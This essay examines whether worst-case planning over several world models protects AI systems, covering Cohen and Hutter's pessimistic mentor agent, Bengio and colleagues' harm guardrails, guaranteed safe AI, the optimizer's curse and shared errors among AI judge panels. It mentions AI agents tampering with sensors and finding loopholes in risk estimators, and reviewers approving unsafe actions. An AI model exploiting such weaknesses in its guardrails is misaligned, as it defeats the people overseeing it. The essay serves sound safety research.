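# Whether worst-case planning favours actions that every included world model misjudges

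## How worst-case planning over a set of world models works

Worst-case planning is a method of choosing actions under uncertainty. The planner uses several predictive models of its surroundings, finds the worst outcome that any of them predicts for each available plan, and chooses the plan whose worst predicted outcome is best. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1940s, engineers and economists adopted it from them, and some AI safety researchers now propose it for AI systems whose mistakes could be very harmful.

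Worst-case planning is attractive because the planner does not have to find out which model is right, as long as one of them is. But if all the models share a mistake about a plan, even the worst of their predictions will not reveal it. One can argue that the method also steers the planner towards such plans, because they are the ones for which every model predicts a good outcome. The opposing argument is that a planner without access to the truth cannot aim at mistakes, and encounters them only because choosing the option that looks best always favours options whose value is overestimated. Weighing these arguments requires an exact statement of the rule and what it guarantees.

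### The rule and its guarantee

A world model is a function that predicts what follows from an action or plan, and so how good the outcome will be. A plan may be a single act, a sequence of acts, or a policy, which is a rule that fixes an action for every situation that could arise. Write V_k(a) for the value that model k predicts for plan a, and T(a) for the value that the plan would really have. The models that the planner takes into account form its model set. The worst-case planner then follows this rule:

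choose the plan a that maximises min_k V_k(a),

where min_k means the lowest value across all models k in the set. This is the maximin rule, which the mathematician Abraham Wald brought into statistical decision theory. Decision theorists call the lowest value of a plan its security level.

Suppose a shipping company must pick a route for a cargo ship and consults three models of weather and sea conditions. The entries below are predicted profits in thousands of dollars.

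| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95 | 90 | 10 | 65 | 10 |
| Coastal | 60 | 55 | 62 | 59 | 55 |
| Southern detour | 50 | 75 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

A company that averages the models' predictions sends the ship by the direct route, which has the highest average despite the storm that model 3 predicts there. A company that follows the maximin rule sends it by the coastal route, because no model predicts less than 55 for that route.

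The guarantee behind the second choice takes one line to prove. Suppose model j is correct, so that V_j(a) = T(a) for every plan a. A minimum cannot exceed any member of the set over which it runs, and therefore

T(a) = V_j(a) ≥ min_k V_k(a).

This holds for every plan, including the one the planner chooses. If any of the three models is correct, the coastal route will earn at least 55, even if the company does not know which model is correct. The assumption that the set contains a correct model is called realizability.

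The equality in the proof depends on realizability. Suppose all three models rely on the same sea chart, and the chart omits a sandbank on the coastal route, so that the true profit there is 20. The inequality on the right still holds by arithmetic, but no model j now satisfies V_j(a) = T(a), and the true value is 35 below the supposed floor. The coastal route is then *overrated by every model*, meaning that its true value is below even the lowest prediction. The floor fails for a plan exactly when every model overrates that plan. Realizability is therefore a stronger condition than the guarantee needs. Even if all the models are wrong, the floor still holds for the plan the planner picks if at least one model predicts a value for that plan that is correct or too low.

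A larger set of models covers more of the ways the world could be, but adding a model can only lower a plan's score or leave it unchanged. Sniedovich illustrates this drawback in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* with a table of ten scenarios. One option yields 3 in all of them, another yields 2 in its worst scenario and about 450 on average, and the maximin rule selects the first. He also stresses that in a problem of Wald's type, the true state of the world is always one of the states under consideration, a condition now called realizability.

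The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that the rule treats nature as an opponent trying to reduce one's gains, when nature has no such motive. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent later answered, in a passage that Sniedovich quotes, that the malevolent opponent is only a device for computing a lower bound on performance. Their answer seems right, but the imaginary opponent can choose only from the models in the set, so the calculation leaves out any hazard that appears in none of them.

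### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In the shipping example, the three models were given. A planner that learns from experience needs a way to choose which models to consult, and Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, provide one for an idealised reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from numerical rewards. Their agent starts with a countable class of world models. Each model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the agent's next action and the whole history. A prior gives every model a positive weight, and after each observation the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models that predicted the observation well gain weight. The updated weights are the posterior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy under a model is a sum of expected future rewards in which later rewards count for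 less, scaled so that it also lies between 0 and 1.

At each time step, the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and adds them to its model set, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β, a fraction the designers fixed in advance. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 and β is 0.9, the set contains the three heaviest models, because the first two weights sum to only 0.8 and the first three sum to 0.92. A β of 0.95 would add the fourth. The agent then searches for the policy whose minimum value across the set is highest. Cohen and Hutter call this highest minimum the pessimistic value.

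An agent of this kind tends to avoid anything new, because some plausible model usually predicts that it will go badly. Cohen and Hutter intend this, but it leaves the agent with little chance to learn. They therefore add a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose actions in the agent's place. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws a world model from its posterior and a model of the mentor's behaviour from a separate posterior, then computes the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world. It defers if X exceeds the pessimistic value Y by more than a random positive amount Z. For example, if X is 0.7 and Y is 0.4, the agent defers when Z is 0.2 but acts for itself when Z is 0.5. It also defers whenever Y is zero, because every policy available to it then has zero value under at least one model in the set.

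Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy at least matches the mentor's in the long run, while the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2, and the pessimistic agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

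Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event E that a program of limited complexity can detect from the history and the current action. It might be a catastrophe that the designers could not have described. The theorem states that, with a probability that approaches one as β approaches one, the agent never causes E for the first time in its whole life. Either the mentor causes E first or E does not happen at all. The lower bound on that probability is

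1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E.

The proof relies on a twin of the true environment, μ_E, which the model class contains for every event E. The twin agrees with the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. Before E happens, observations can't distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed share c_E of the true environment's weight. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the model set. Any action that would cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or calls the mentor. The twin is a wrong model, since the world will often carry on quite well after something unprecedented, but its error protects the agent because it is pessimistic.

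The bound can require a β very close to 1. If the true world model has a prior weight of 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, the formula gives a negative number for a β of 0.99, which guarantees nothing. A β of 0.9999 gives a guarantee of 90 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight on the true model and so allow a lower β. Such strong pessimism still has practical drawbacks, and they cite earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

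The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment belongs to the class. Under this assumption, Doob's martingale inequality shows that the posterior weight on the truth is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight. If the truth is not in the class, it has no weight to bound, and the argument that keeps the twin in the set fails. Cohen and Hutter regard the assumption as innocuous for a class as large as all the world models that a computer can approximate, which is reasonable. But no one can compute a posterior over that class, and they do not claim otherwise. They offer the agent as an ideal that may inspire tractable approximations. Any such approximation has to use a far smaller class, for which realizability is a substantial claim about the world.

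### Bounding harm by a cautious but plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the worst case to individual actions rather than a whole policy. Another system proposes an action, and a guardrail should reject it if the probability of harm is too high. The true probability depends on the true theory of the world, which no one knows, so Bengio and colleagues look for an upper bound on that probability that a machine could estimate from data.

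Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member holds a theory that fits all the available data, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody can tell which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member may be outvoted. If they instead adopt the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it cannot be lower than the true probability. The one-line proof is the same as in the shipping example, but with a maximum of harm in place of a minimum of value. Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues correct for the posterior weight of each.

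The correction depends on how the data are generated. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate. The guardrail can then pick the theory that maximises posterior weight times predicted harm, which is both cautious and plausible. After some finite number of observations, this theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

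An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce such tidy data, so for that case Bengio and colleagues build a set of credible theories. They rank the theories by weight and admit each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They take the highest harm prediction in the set. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every moment. For a prior weight of 0.01 and a tolerated failure rate δ of 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail has to include some very improbable theories.

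Planning over a set of theories can help prevent sensor tampering, which averaging handles poorly. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and a rival describes when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data will separate them. They differ only about plans that tamper with the sensors. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the recording process first fails, so the planner can still reject a first attempt at tampering based on a theory that counts it as harm.

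They also tested the guardrails in a small simulation. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and the episode ends in an explosion if any reward exceeds a threshold. A string of ten binary digits, hidden from the agent, determines the average rewards. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near one, the guardrail rejected few actions, the agent died often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of the dangerous actions. The experiment shows how hard it is to set the level of caution. It does not test what happens without realizability, because the agent begins with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings, and the true string is one of them.

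All of these bounds require the prior to give the true theory positive weight, as Bengio and colleagues say repeatedly. They twice consider what follows if the prior leaves out the true theory. For independent data, they note that the posterior will then concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, which is how far a theory's probabilities for the observations depart from the true ones. But a theory can be closest on the data the system has gathered and still be badly wrong about the harm of an action that nobody has tried.

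Their other example is a coin whose true probability of heads is 1/2. The prior puts all its weight on two theories, one with a probability p above 1/2 and the other with 1 − p. The two are equally close to the truth, and the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Suppose that heads means harm and p is 0.7. When the theory with 0.7 holds only a tenth of the weight, its product of weight and harm probability is 0.07, against 0.27 for the theory with 0.3. The guardrail for independent data then selects the milder theory and estimates the risk at 0.3, when it is really 0.5. An unweighted maximum would avoid this underestimate, because the theory with 0.7 overstates the harm. If both theories put the probability of harm below 0.5, neither weighting them nor taking the maximum would fix the error.

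Two of the open problems that Bengio and colleagues list bear on the model set. They would like bounds that need only partial explanations of the evidence, so that no single model has to describe the whole world correctly. (Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory whose hypotheses may leave part of the world unspecified, has a similar aim.) They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Their bounds compare the guardrail's estimate with the truth for any given action, but don't cover what kind of action an agent will tend to propose once it has to get past the guardrail.

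### The place of the world model in guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of research programmes that both pieces of work fit into. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model, which may be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, predicts how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or bounds the probability that it fails to. They also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

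The harm bounds fit this scheme closely. The theories serve as the world model, the harm variable as the specification, and the guardrail as the verifier. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no separate verifier. Its designers build caution into the choice of policy instead, and rewards serve as the specification.

The phrase "relative to the world model" imposes the same condition as realizability. To the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model well enough, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. They add that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This last point is a good defence of the programme against its rivals, but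 the explicit assumptions can still be false. They acknowledge, for example, that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In such a case, the proof can be sound even though the model omits the weakness.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation for world models that are sometimes wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. The error rate has to hold along the path that the chosen policy actually takes, and a rate measured under ordinary behaviour may not carry over to a plan selected for its high score. One reason for doubt is the optimizer's curse, the tendency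 of the highest-scoring option to owe part of its score to error. As a further safeguard, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and handing over to a trustworthy backup if any appear, which helps when the signs come before the damage.

Both lines of work have changed since 2024. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on Dalrymple's approach. Its programme director, Ammann, recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original thesis of early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes the goal as provable security for some of the most widely used software and hardware. Realizability is easier to defend for software and hardware than for an economy or an ecosystem, because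 people wrote the code and designed the circuits, but the attacks on verified systems show that it isn't certain even there.

Bengio's work continues at LawZero, where he is co-president and scientific director. LawZero has published a formal safety case for Scientist AI, a predictor trained only to estimate the probabilities of events. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the training as a way to approximate the Bayesian posterior over questions in natural language. That would address the problem of computing posteriors over theories too large to write down, but the approximation is learned, and the 2024 bounds do not cover its mistakes.

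Each of these programmes relies on the planner or guardrail consulting at least one model that does not underestimate the danger of the plan in question, though the models need not be perfect. This raises the question of what happens when every included model is wrong about the same plans.

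## How choosing the best-looking option selects for error

Even a planner that uses only one world model tends to pick plans that the model overrates. This happens because the planner chooses the highest score, whether or not that score is a worst case, so the effect is easiest to see with one model. The model's error about plan a is e(a) = V(a) − T(a), where V(a) is the model's score and T(a) is the true value, so a positive error means the model overrates the plan. The planner sees only V(a), which is the true value plus the error, and picks the plan with the highest V(a). A plan can come first because it is good, because the model overrates it, or both. The selection effect is the tendency of the model to overrate the chosen plan more than the average plan.

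### The size of the effect

Decision analysts call the resulting overestimate the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest example has three options, each worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, an analyst who picks the one with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

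The overestimate grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen option, in standard deviations | Upper limit, √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The middle column has no exact formula, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, so the larger values come from numerical integration or simulation. SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) simulated 5,000 samples of 1,000 draws each and found an average maximum of about 3.2.

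The last column gives an upper limit on the chosen option's expected error that holds more generally. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve by keeping the best of several candidates, proves this limit in two steps. First, the chosen option's error cannot exceed the largest error among all K options. Second, if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the expected value of that largest error is at most s√(2 ln K). This holds even if the options differ in true value and their errors are correlated. With a million options the limit is only 5.3s, though errors with heavier tails can exceed it.

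Smith and Winkler also consider errors that are common to all the options, such as a wrong estimate of the oil in a field that a company could develop in several ways. Suppose two options are equally good, and the analyst overrates or underrates each by 1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the average overestimate of the chosen option is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If both options always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero because neither option ever looks better than the other, although each estimate is still wrong by 1.

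Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect directly in language models. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, they had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. They then compared the gains on those test questions with the gains on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection.

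Their statistical model separates real differences between candidates from noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and σ that of the noise that differs between them. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is then w = s² / (s² + σ²). If errors common to all the candidates average zero, the best-scoring candidate's gain is overestimated on average by

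(1 − w) · √(s² + σ²) · κ,

where κ is the middle column of the table. With s = 3 and σ = 4 percentage points, w is 0.36, and the overestimate for four candidates is 0.64 × 5 × 1.03, or about 3.3 points. If the candidates are equally good, w is zero and the formula gives Smith and Winkler's result.

Hu and Tang adjusted the prediction to account for the loops accepting only apparent gains. They tested it on changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier choice had used the test questions. With 16 test questions, the predicted average overestimate was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. With 256 questions, the prediction was 1.3 and the observed average was 0.1. The close match at 16 questions holds only on average, since on one task the prediction was 7.0 and the observed figure was 12.9. Still, the results suggest that the selection effect matters outside textbook examples.

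### Why selection favours flattering errors

The general argument does not need normal distributions. Suppose the errors are independent across options and independent of the true values. Take any one option and hold everything about the others fixed. Raising its error raises its estimate, which can move the option into first place but never out of it. The probability p(e) that the planner chooses the option therefore never falls as its error e rises, and so e and p(e) cannot have a negative covariance. If P is the option's overall probability of coming first, then

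E[e | chosen] − E[e] = Cov(e, p(e)) / P ≥ 0.

If all the options have the same average error, the expected error of the chosen one is at least that average.

This shows that the chosen option's error is above average, but it can still be negative. If a cautious model underrates every option by 2 on average, with the same noise as in the three-option example, the chosen option's average error is −2 + 0.85 = −1.15. The planner still underrates its choice, but by less than it underrates the average option. A positive error can also be harmless. Adding 50 to every prediction makes the planner far too optimistic but doesn't change which option it chooses.

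The independence assumption also matters. If a model predicts half the true value of every option, its errors for options worth 20, 60 and 100 are −10, −30 and −50. The planner picks the option worth 100, which the model underestimates most.

Smith and Winkler have another proof, which does without independence but requires unbiased estimates. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. Let a* be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as b, and its true value is no higher than that of b. Subtracting true values from estimates gives

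e(a*) ≥ e(b).

This inequality holds in every decision. If the estimates are unbiased, the expected error of b is zero, so the expected error of the chosen option is zero or more. If they are biased, it follows only that the planner overrates its choice at least as much as it overrates the best option, or underrates its choice no more than it underrates the best option.

### Why noisy estimates attract the choice

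So far all the options have had equally noisy estimates. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the selection effect can also change which option the planner chooses. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with ten options. Five are truly worth 10 each, and the planner's estimates of them have noise with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 100.

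The highest estimate among the five good options averages 10 + 2 × 1.16, or about 12.3. Among the five bad ones it averages −20 + 100 × 1.16, or about 96. If the noise is normal and independent, a bad option has the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time. The option the planner chooses is then worth about −17 on average, but its estimate averages about 99. Picking at random would do better, averaging −5. The planner consistently favours the options with the noisiest estimates, even though each estimate is unbiased.

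Yudkowsky uses the example to introduce Goodhart's Curse, a name that combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's Law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Goodhart's Curse is the tendency of a powerful optimiser to find the places where a measure exceeds the true value it should track, even if the optimiser is only maximising the measure. A wider search includes more such places. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the simplest mechanism of this kind regressional Goodhart. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high measure selects for both the goal and the noise.

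If a planner has a measure of how noisy its estimates are, it can subtract a penalty from the noisier ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies an uncertainty penalty when choosing the best of N candidate outputs. In Yudkowsky's example, such a penalty changes the odds considerably.

| How the planner scores an option | Probability of choosing a bad option |
|---|---|
| Its estimate | 90% |
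| Its estimate minus one standard deviation of noise | 40% |
| Its estimate minus two standard deviations | 5% |
| The lowest of five estimates with independent noise | 4% |

The last row shows the maximin rule with five models. The planner doesn't need to know the size of the noise, because the spread of the models' predictions indicates it. The predictions typically differ by hundreds of units for each bad option and by only a few for each good one, so taking the lowest prediction penalises the bad options much more heavily. This is a strong argument for worst-case planning, but it depends on the models making different errors. If all five made identical errors, their predictions would always match, and the probability of choosing a bad option would return to 90 per cent.

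### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend treating an estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose that the true values of options like these vary around a mean m with standard deviation s, and that the estimate of option a has noise with standard deviation σ. If both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is

m + w · (V(a) − m),

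where w = s² / (s² + σ²), as before. A precise estimate has a w close to 1 and hardly changes. A very noisy one has a w close to 0 and ends up near m.

The true values in Yudkowsky's example have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which makes w about 0.98 for the good options and about 0.02 for the bad ones. A good option with an estimate of 12.3 has a corrected estimate of about 12, while a bad option with an estimate of 96 has a corrected estimate of about −3. The bad option would need an original estimate near 770, almost eight standard deviations above its true value, to overtake the good one.

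Done correctly, the correction also removes the average overestimate, however strongly the planner selects for high estimates. The corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that would have produced the same evidence. The planner chooses using only that evidence, so an option's coming first gives no further information about its value. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided is therefore true of a raw measure with independent noise, but not of a correctly adjusted estimate. The adjusted estimate's errors are no longer independent of the true values, because it tends to be too low for exceptionally good options, much as in the halving model.

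All of this requires knowledge that a planner may not have: the mean and spread of the true values, the noise in each estimate, the correlations between errors and, if the distributions are not normal, their shapes. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get these probability distributions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so under selection. If the planner in the ten-option example believed that the bad options also had a noise of only 2, it would lower a bad option's estimate of 96 to about 94 and still choose that option.

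Yudkowsky similarly objects that a wide search would also find flaws in the prior or in the estimates of noise. He has the same worry about relying on an AI's uncertainty as a warning sign. Systematic error is a problem even if the planner knows the noise exactly. If the model overrates every plan that involves some new technology by 50, that error does not vary from one estimate to the next, and a correction for random noise leaves most of it in place whenever w is close to 1. Hu and Tang got the numbers for their correction from a separate pilot in which they scored every candidate on held-out questions. A planner whose options are new and dangerous can't easily run such a pilot.

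### Disappointment and regret

An overestimate and a bad choice are different things, and the optimizer's curse guarantees only the first. Disappointment is the amount by which the estimate of the chosen option exceeds its true value. Regret is the amount by which the true value of the best available option exceeds that of the chosen one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, define both for experiments that compare several treatments and connect them with an identity:

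disappointment = (estimate of the chosen option − true value of the best option) + regret.

In Yudkowsky's example, the average disappointment is about 116, of which 89 comes from the term in brackets and 27 is regret. In Smith and Winkler's example with three worthless options, the average disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is always zero, because no better option exists. Regret can also occur without disappointment. A planner might correctly predict that one plan will earn 50 and choose it over another that would have earned 70, because they predicted that the other would earn only 45.

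Smith and Winkler also looked at three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a noise of one. A simulation error made the disappointment figures in the original paper too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When Δ is 1, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. When Δ is 3, the analyst picks the best option 98 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.07. Average regret instead rises and then falls, from zero when Δ is 0 to at least 0.27 when Δ is 1 and back to nearly zero when Δ is 3.

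The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This is right if the estimates are equally noisy and the planner has no reason to expect more from one option than from another. The Bayesian correction then lowers high estimates without changing their order, so the planner makes the same choice and has the same regret. Berman and colleagues likewise recommend using uncorrected estimates to minimise regret, based on simulations in which the treatments differed. Gelman's description does not fit the ten-option example, where unequal noise puts the options in the wrong order and the correction removes almost all the regret.

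Overestimates can also cause regret when the alternative is to change nothing. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites after the first round really improved on the current instructions. If the average rewrite lowers performance by 3 points, the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the independent noise has a standard deviation of 4, then the Bayesian rule for a single round accepts a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds 3 × 16/9, or about 5.3 points. A loop that accepts any apparent gain will often make things worse. Over whole runs, however, the Bayesian rule that Hu and Tang tested did not beat the simple rule of accepting any apparent gain. They did not isolate the cause, but one possible reason is that the current version had itself won by luck on the same questions, which made its inflated score harder to beat.

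A worst-case planner makes this kind of comparison whenever it can ask for help. In the earlier example, Cohen and Hutter's agent deferred to a mentor because the mentor's estimated value was 0.7 and the agent's own pessimistic value was 0.4. If every model in the agent's set overrates its plan and the pessimistic value rises to 0.6, the mentor's lead shrinks to 0.1. That no longer exceeds the random amount of 0.2, so the agent acts without the mentor.

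## Shared errors, private errors and what agreement can show

In the ten-option example, taking the lowest of five estimates helped greatly when the models' errors were independent and not at all when they were identical. Real models fall between these extremes, so how well this method protects a planner depends on how much of their error the models share.

### Splitting the error

Write the prediction of model k for plan a as

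V_k(a) = T(a) + c(a) + u_k(a).

T(a) is the plan's true value, as before. The shared error c(a) is the same for every model, and the private error u_k(a) is the part that belongs to model k alone. Neither T(a) nor c(a) depends on k, so both come out of the minimum:

min_k V_k(a) = T(a) + c(a) + min_k u_k(a).

Taking the worst case therefore changes only the private error term. The score still includes the full shared error, however many models the planner uses.

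The coastal route, for example, has a true profit of 20 because of a sandbank that the sea chart omits. If the omission adds 40 to every prediction and the private errors are 0, −5 and 2, the three models predict 60, 55 and 62, as in the table. The lowest prediction, 55, is still 35 too high because it includes the full shared error of 40, offset only by a private error of −5.

Two quantities describe a plan without separating the shared part of the error from the private parts. The *consensus error* is the average prediction minus the true value, here 59 − 20 = 39. The *gap* is the average prediction minus the lowest one, here 59 − 55 = 4. The lowest prediction exceeds the true value by the consensus error minus the gap, which gives the 35 found earlier. Every model overrates a plan exactly when its consensus error exceeds its gap. The planner can calculate the gap from its own predictions,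 but it can't calculate the consensus error because it doesn't know the true value.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averages and disagreement reveal about the two kinds of error. They study panels of AI judges that score candidate responses, and they define disagreement as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the shared and private errors are independent and average zero, then for J judges

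variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

Private error appears in both formulas, but shared error appears only in the first. Consider two panels of five judges with normally distributed errors.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of shared error | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of each private error | 1 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the average score's error | 5.0 | 2.4 |
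| Expected disagreement | 0.8 | 20 |
| Average reduction from taking the lowest score | 1.2 | 5.8 |

Panel A's average is about half as accurate as panel B's, but its judges hardly disagree because their errors are mostly shared. The worst-case rule therefore applies a smaller reduction to panel A than to panel B. Enlarging panel A to a hundred judges would leave the error of its average at 5.0. Agreement between models is evidence that their private errors are small, but it doesn't show how large their shared error is.

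### What the scores cannot reveal

A more elaborate statistic would not help, because the scores do not contain the missing information. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. Take any function h that assigns a number to each plan. Add it to the true values and subtract it from every model's error:

T′(a) = T(a) + h(a), e′_k(a) = e_k(a) − h(a).

The two changes cancel, so each prediction V_k(a) stays the same, as do the averages, minimums and disagreements, although the plans now have different true values. In their version, h has to average zero across the candidates because they put constant errors into a separate term. Without that convention, any h works.

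The predicted profits for the coastal route are 60, 55 and 62. The true profit could be 20, with errors of 40, 35 and 42, or it could be 60, with errors of 0, −5 and 2. A company with only these predictions therefore cannot tell whether there is a sandbank.

To tell these possibilities apart, the company needs either a measurement from outside the models or an assumption about their errors. Realizability is one such assumption. If it holds, the true profit must be 55, 60 or 62, and cannot be 20. Realizability can therefore support a guarantee when agreement between models cannot. The outcomes of earlier voyages would provide outside measurements, but they would show the shared error only for routes that ships have already taken.

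### Where shared errors come from

The simplest source of shared error is common data. Three models that rely on a chart that omits a sandbank will all miss it, and so will a fourth that uses the same chart. Models can also share a simplification. If all three use monthly averages for wave height, they will all underestimate the danger of a short storm, even with perfect data. Models may also all omit the same mechanism, as when proofs of software security leave out the hardware's physical properties.

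*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) illustrates the first source with a simulation in which three AI reviewers vote on whether to approve an action, and a fault is planted in the evidence. When the reviewers shared that evidence and two votes were enough for approval, they approved an unsafe action 97.3 per cent of the time. Using different models as reviewers reduced this only to 96.8 per cent. Giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7 per cent, and also requiring unanimous approval reduced it to about 0.1 per cent. Because the faults were programmed into the simulation, the figures show how the mechanism works but do not measure how common it is. They also show that letting one reviewer block an action works far better when the reviewers' evidence differs.

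The way a planner chooses its models can make shared errors more likely. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) point out in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* that, under standard conditions, models drawn from a Bayesian posterior become more alike as data accumulate, so their errors no longer cancel. If the model class does not contain the truth, the models converge on the same wrong answer. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Bengio and colleagues' guardrail both use posterior weight to decide which models to consult, although their strict settings keep some improbable models.

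Testing can have a similar effect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging several versions of a program makes each one more reliable but may make them less diverse. If engineers run the same tests on every version, the faults that remain are the ones those tests miss.

### Independently written programs

Models can fail together even if they share neither data nor designers, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Software engineers studied this in the 1980s in N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a voting system compares the outputs. The method is most valuable if the versions fail independently.

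Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work does not guarantee independent failure. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If n versions come from separate random draws, the probability that they all fail on that input is θ(x)^n. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(all n fail) = E[θ(X)^n] ≥ (E[θ(X)])^n.

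If we treated the failures as independent, we would predict the expression on the right. For two versions, the two sides differ by the variance of θ(X), so this prediction is correct only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose half of all possible versions of a program fail on a particular 1 per cent of inputs, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs on average. If their failures were independent, three versions would fail together once in eight million inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, they fail together once in 800, even if the programmers work separately.

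More versions still help in this example, because each new one has a 50 per cent chance of handling a hard input correctly. They do not help on inputs where θ(x) equals 1. If the specification omits a case that matters, every version written from it will fail there, and the probability of joint failure cannot fall below the frequency of that case.

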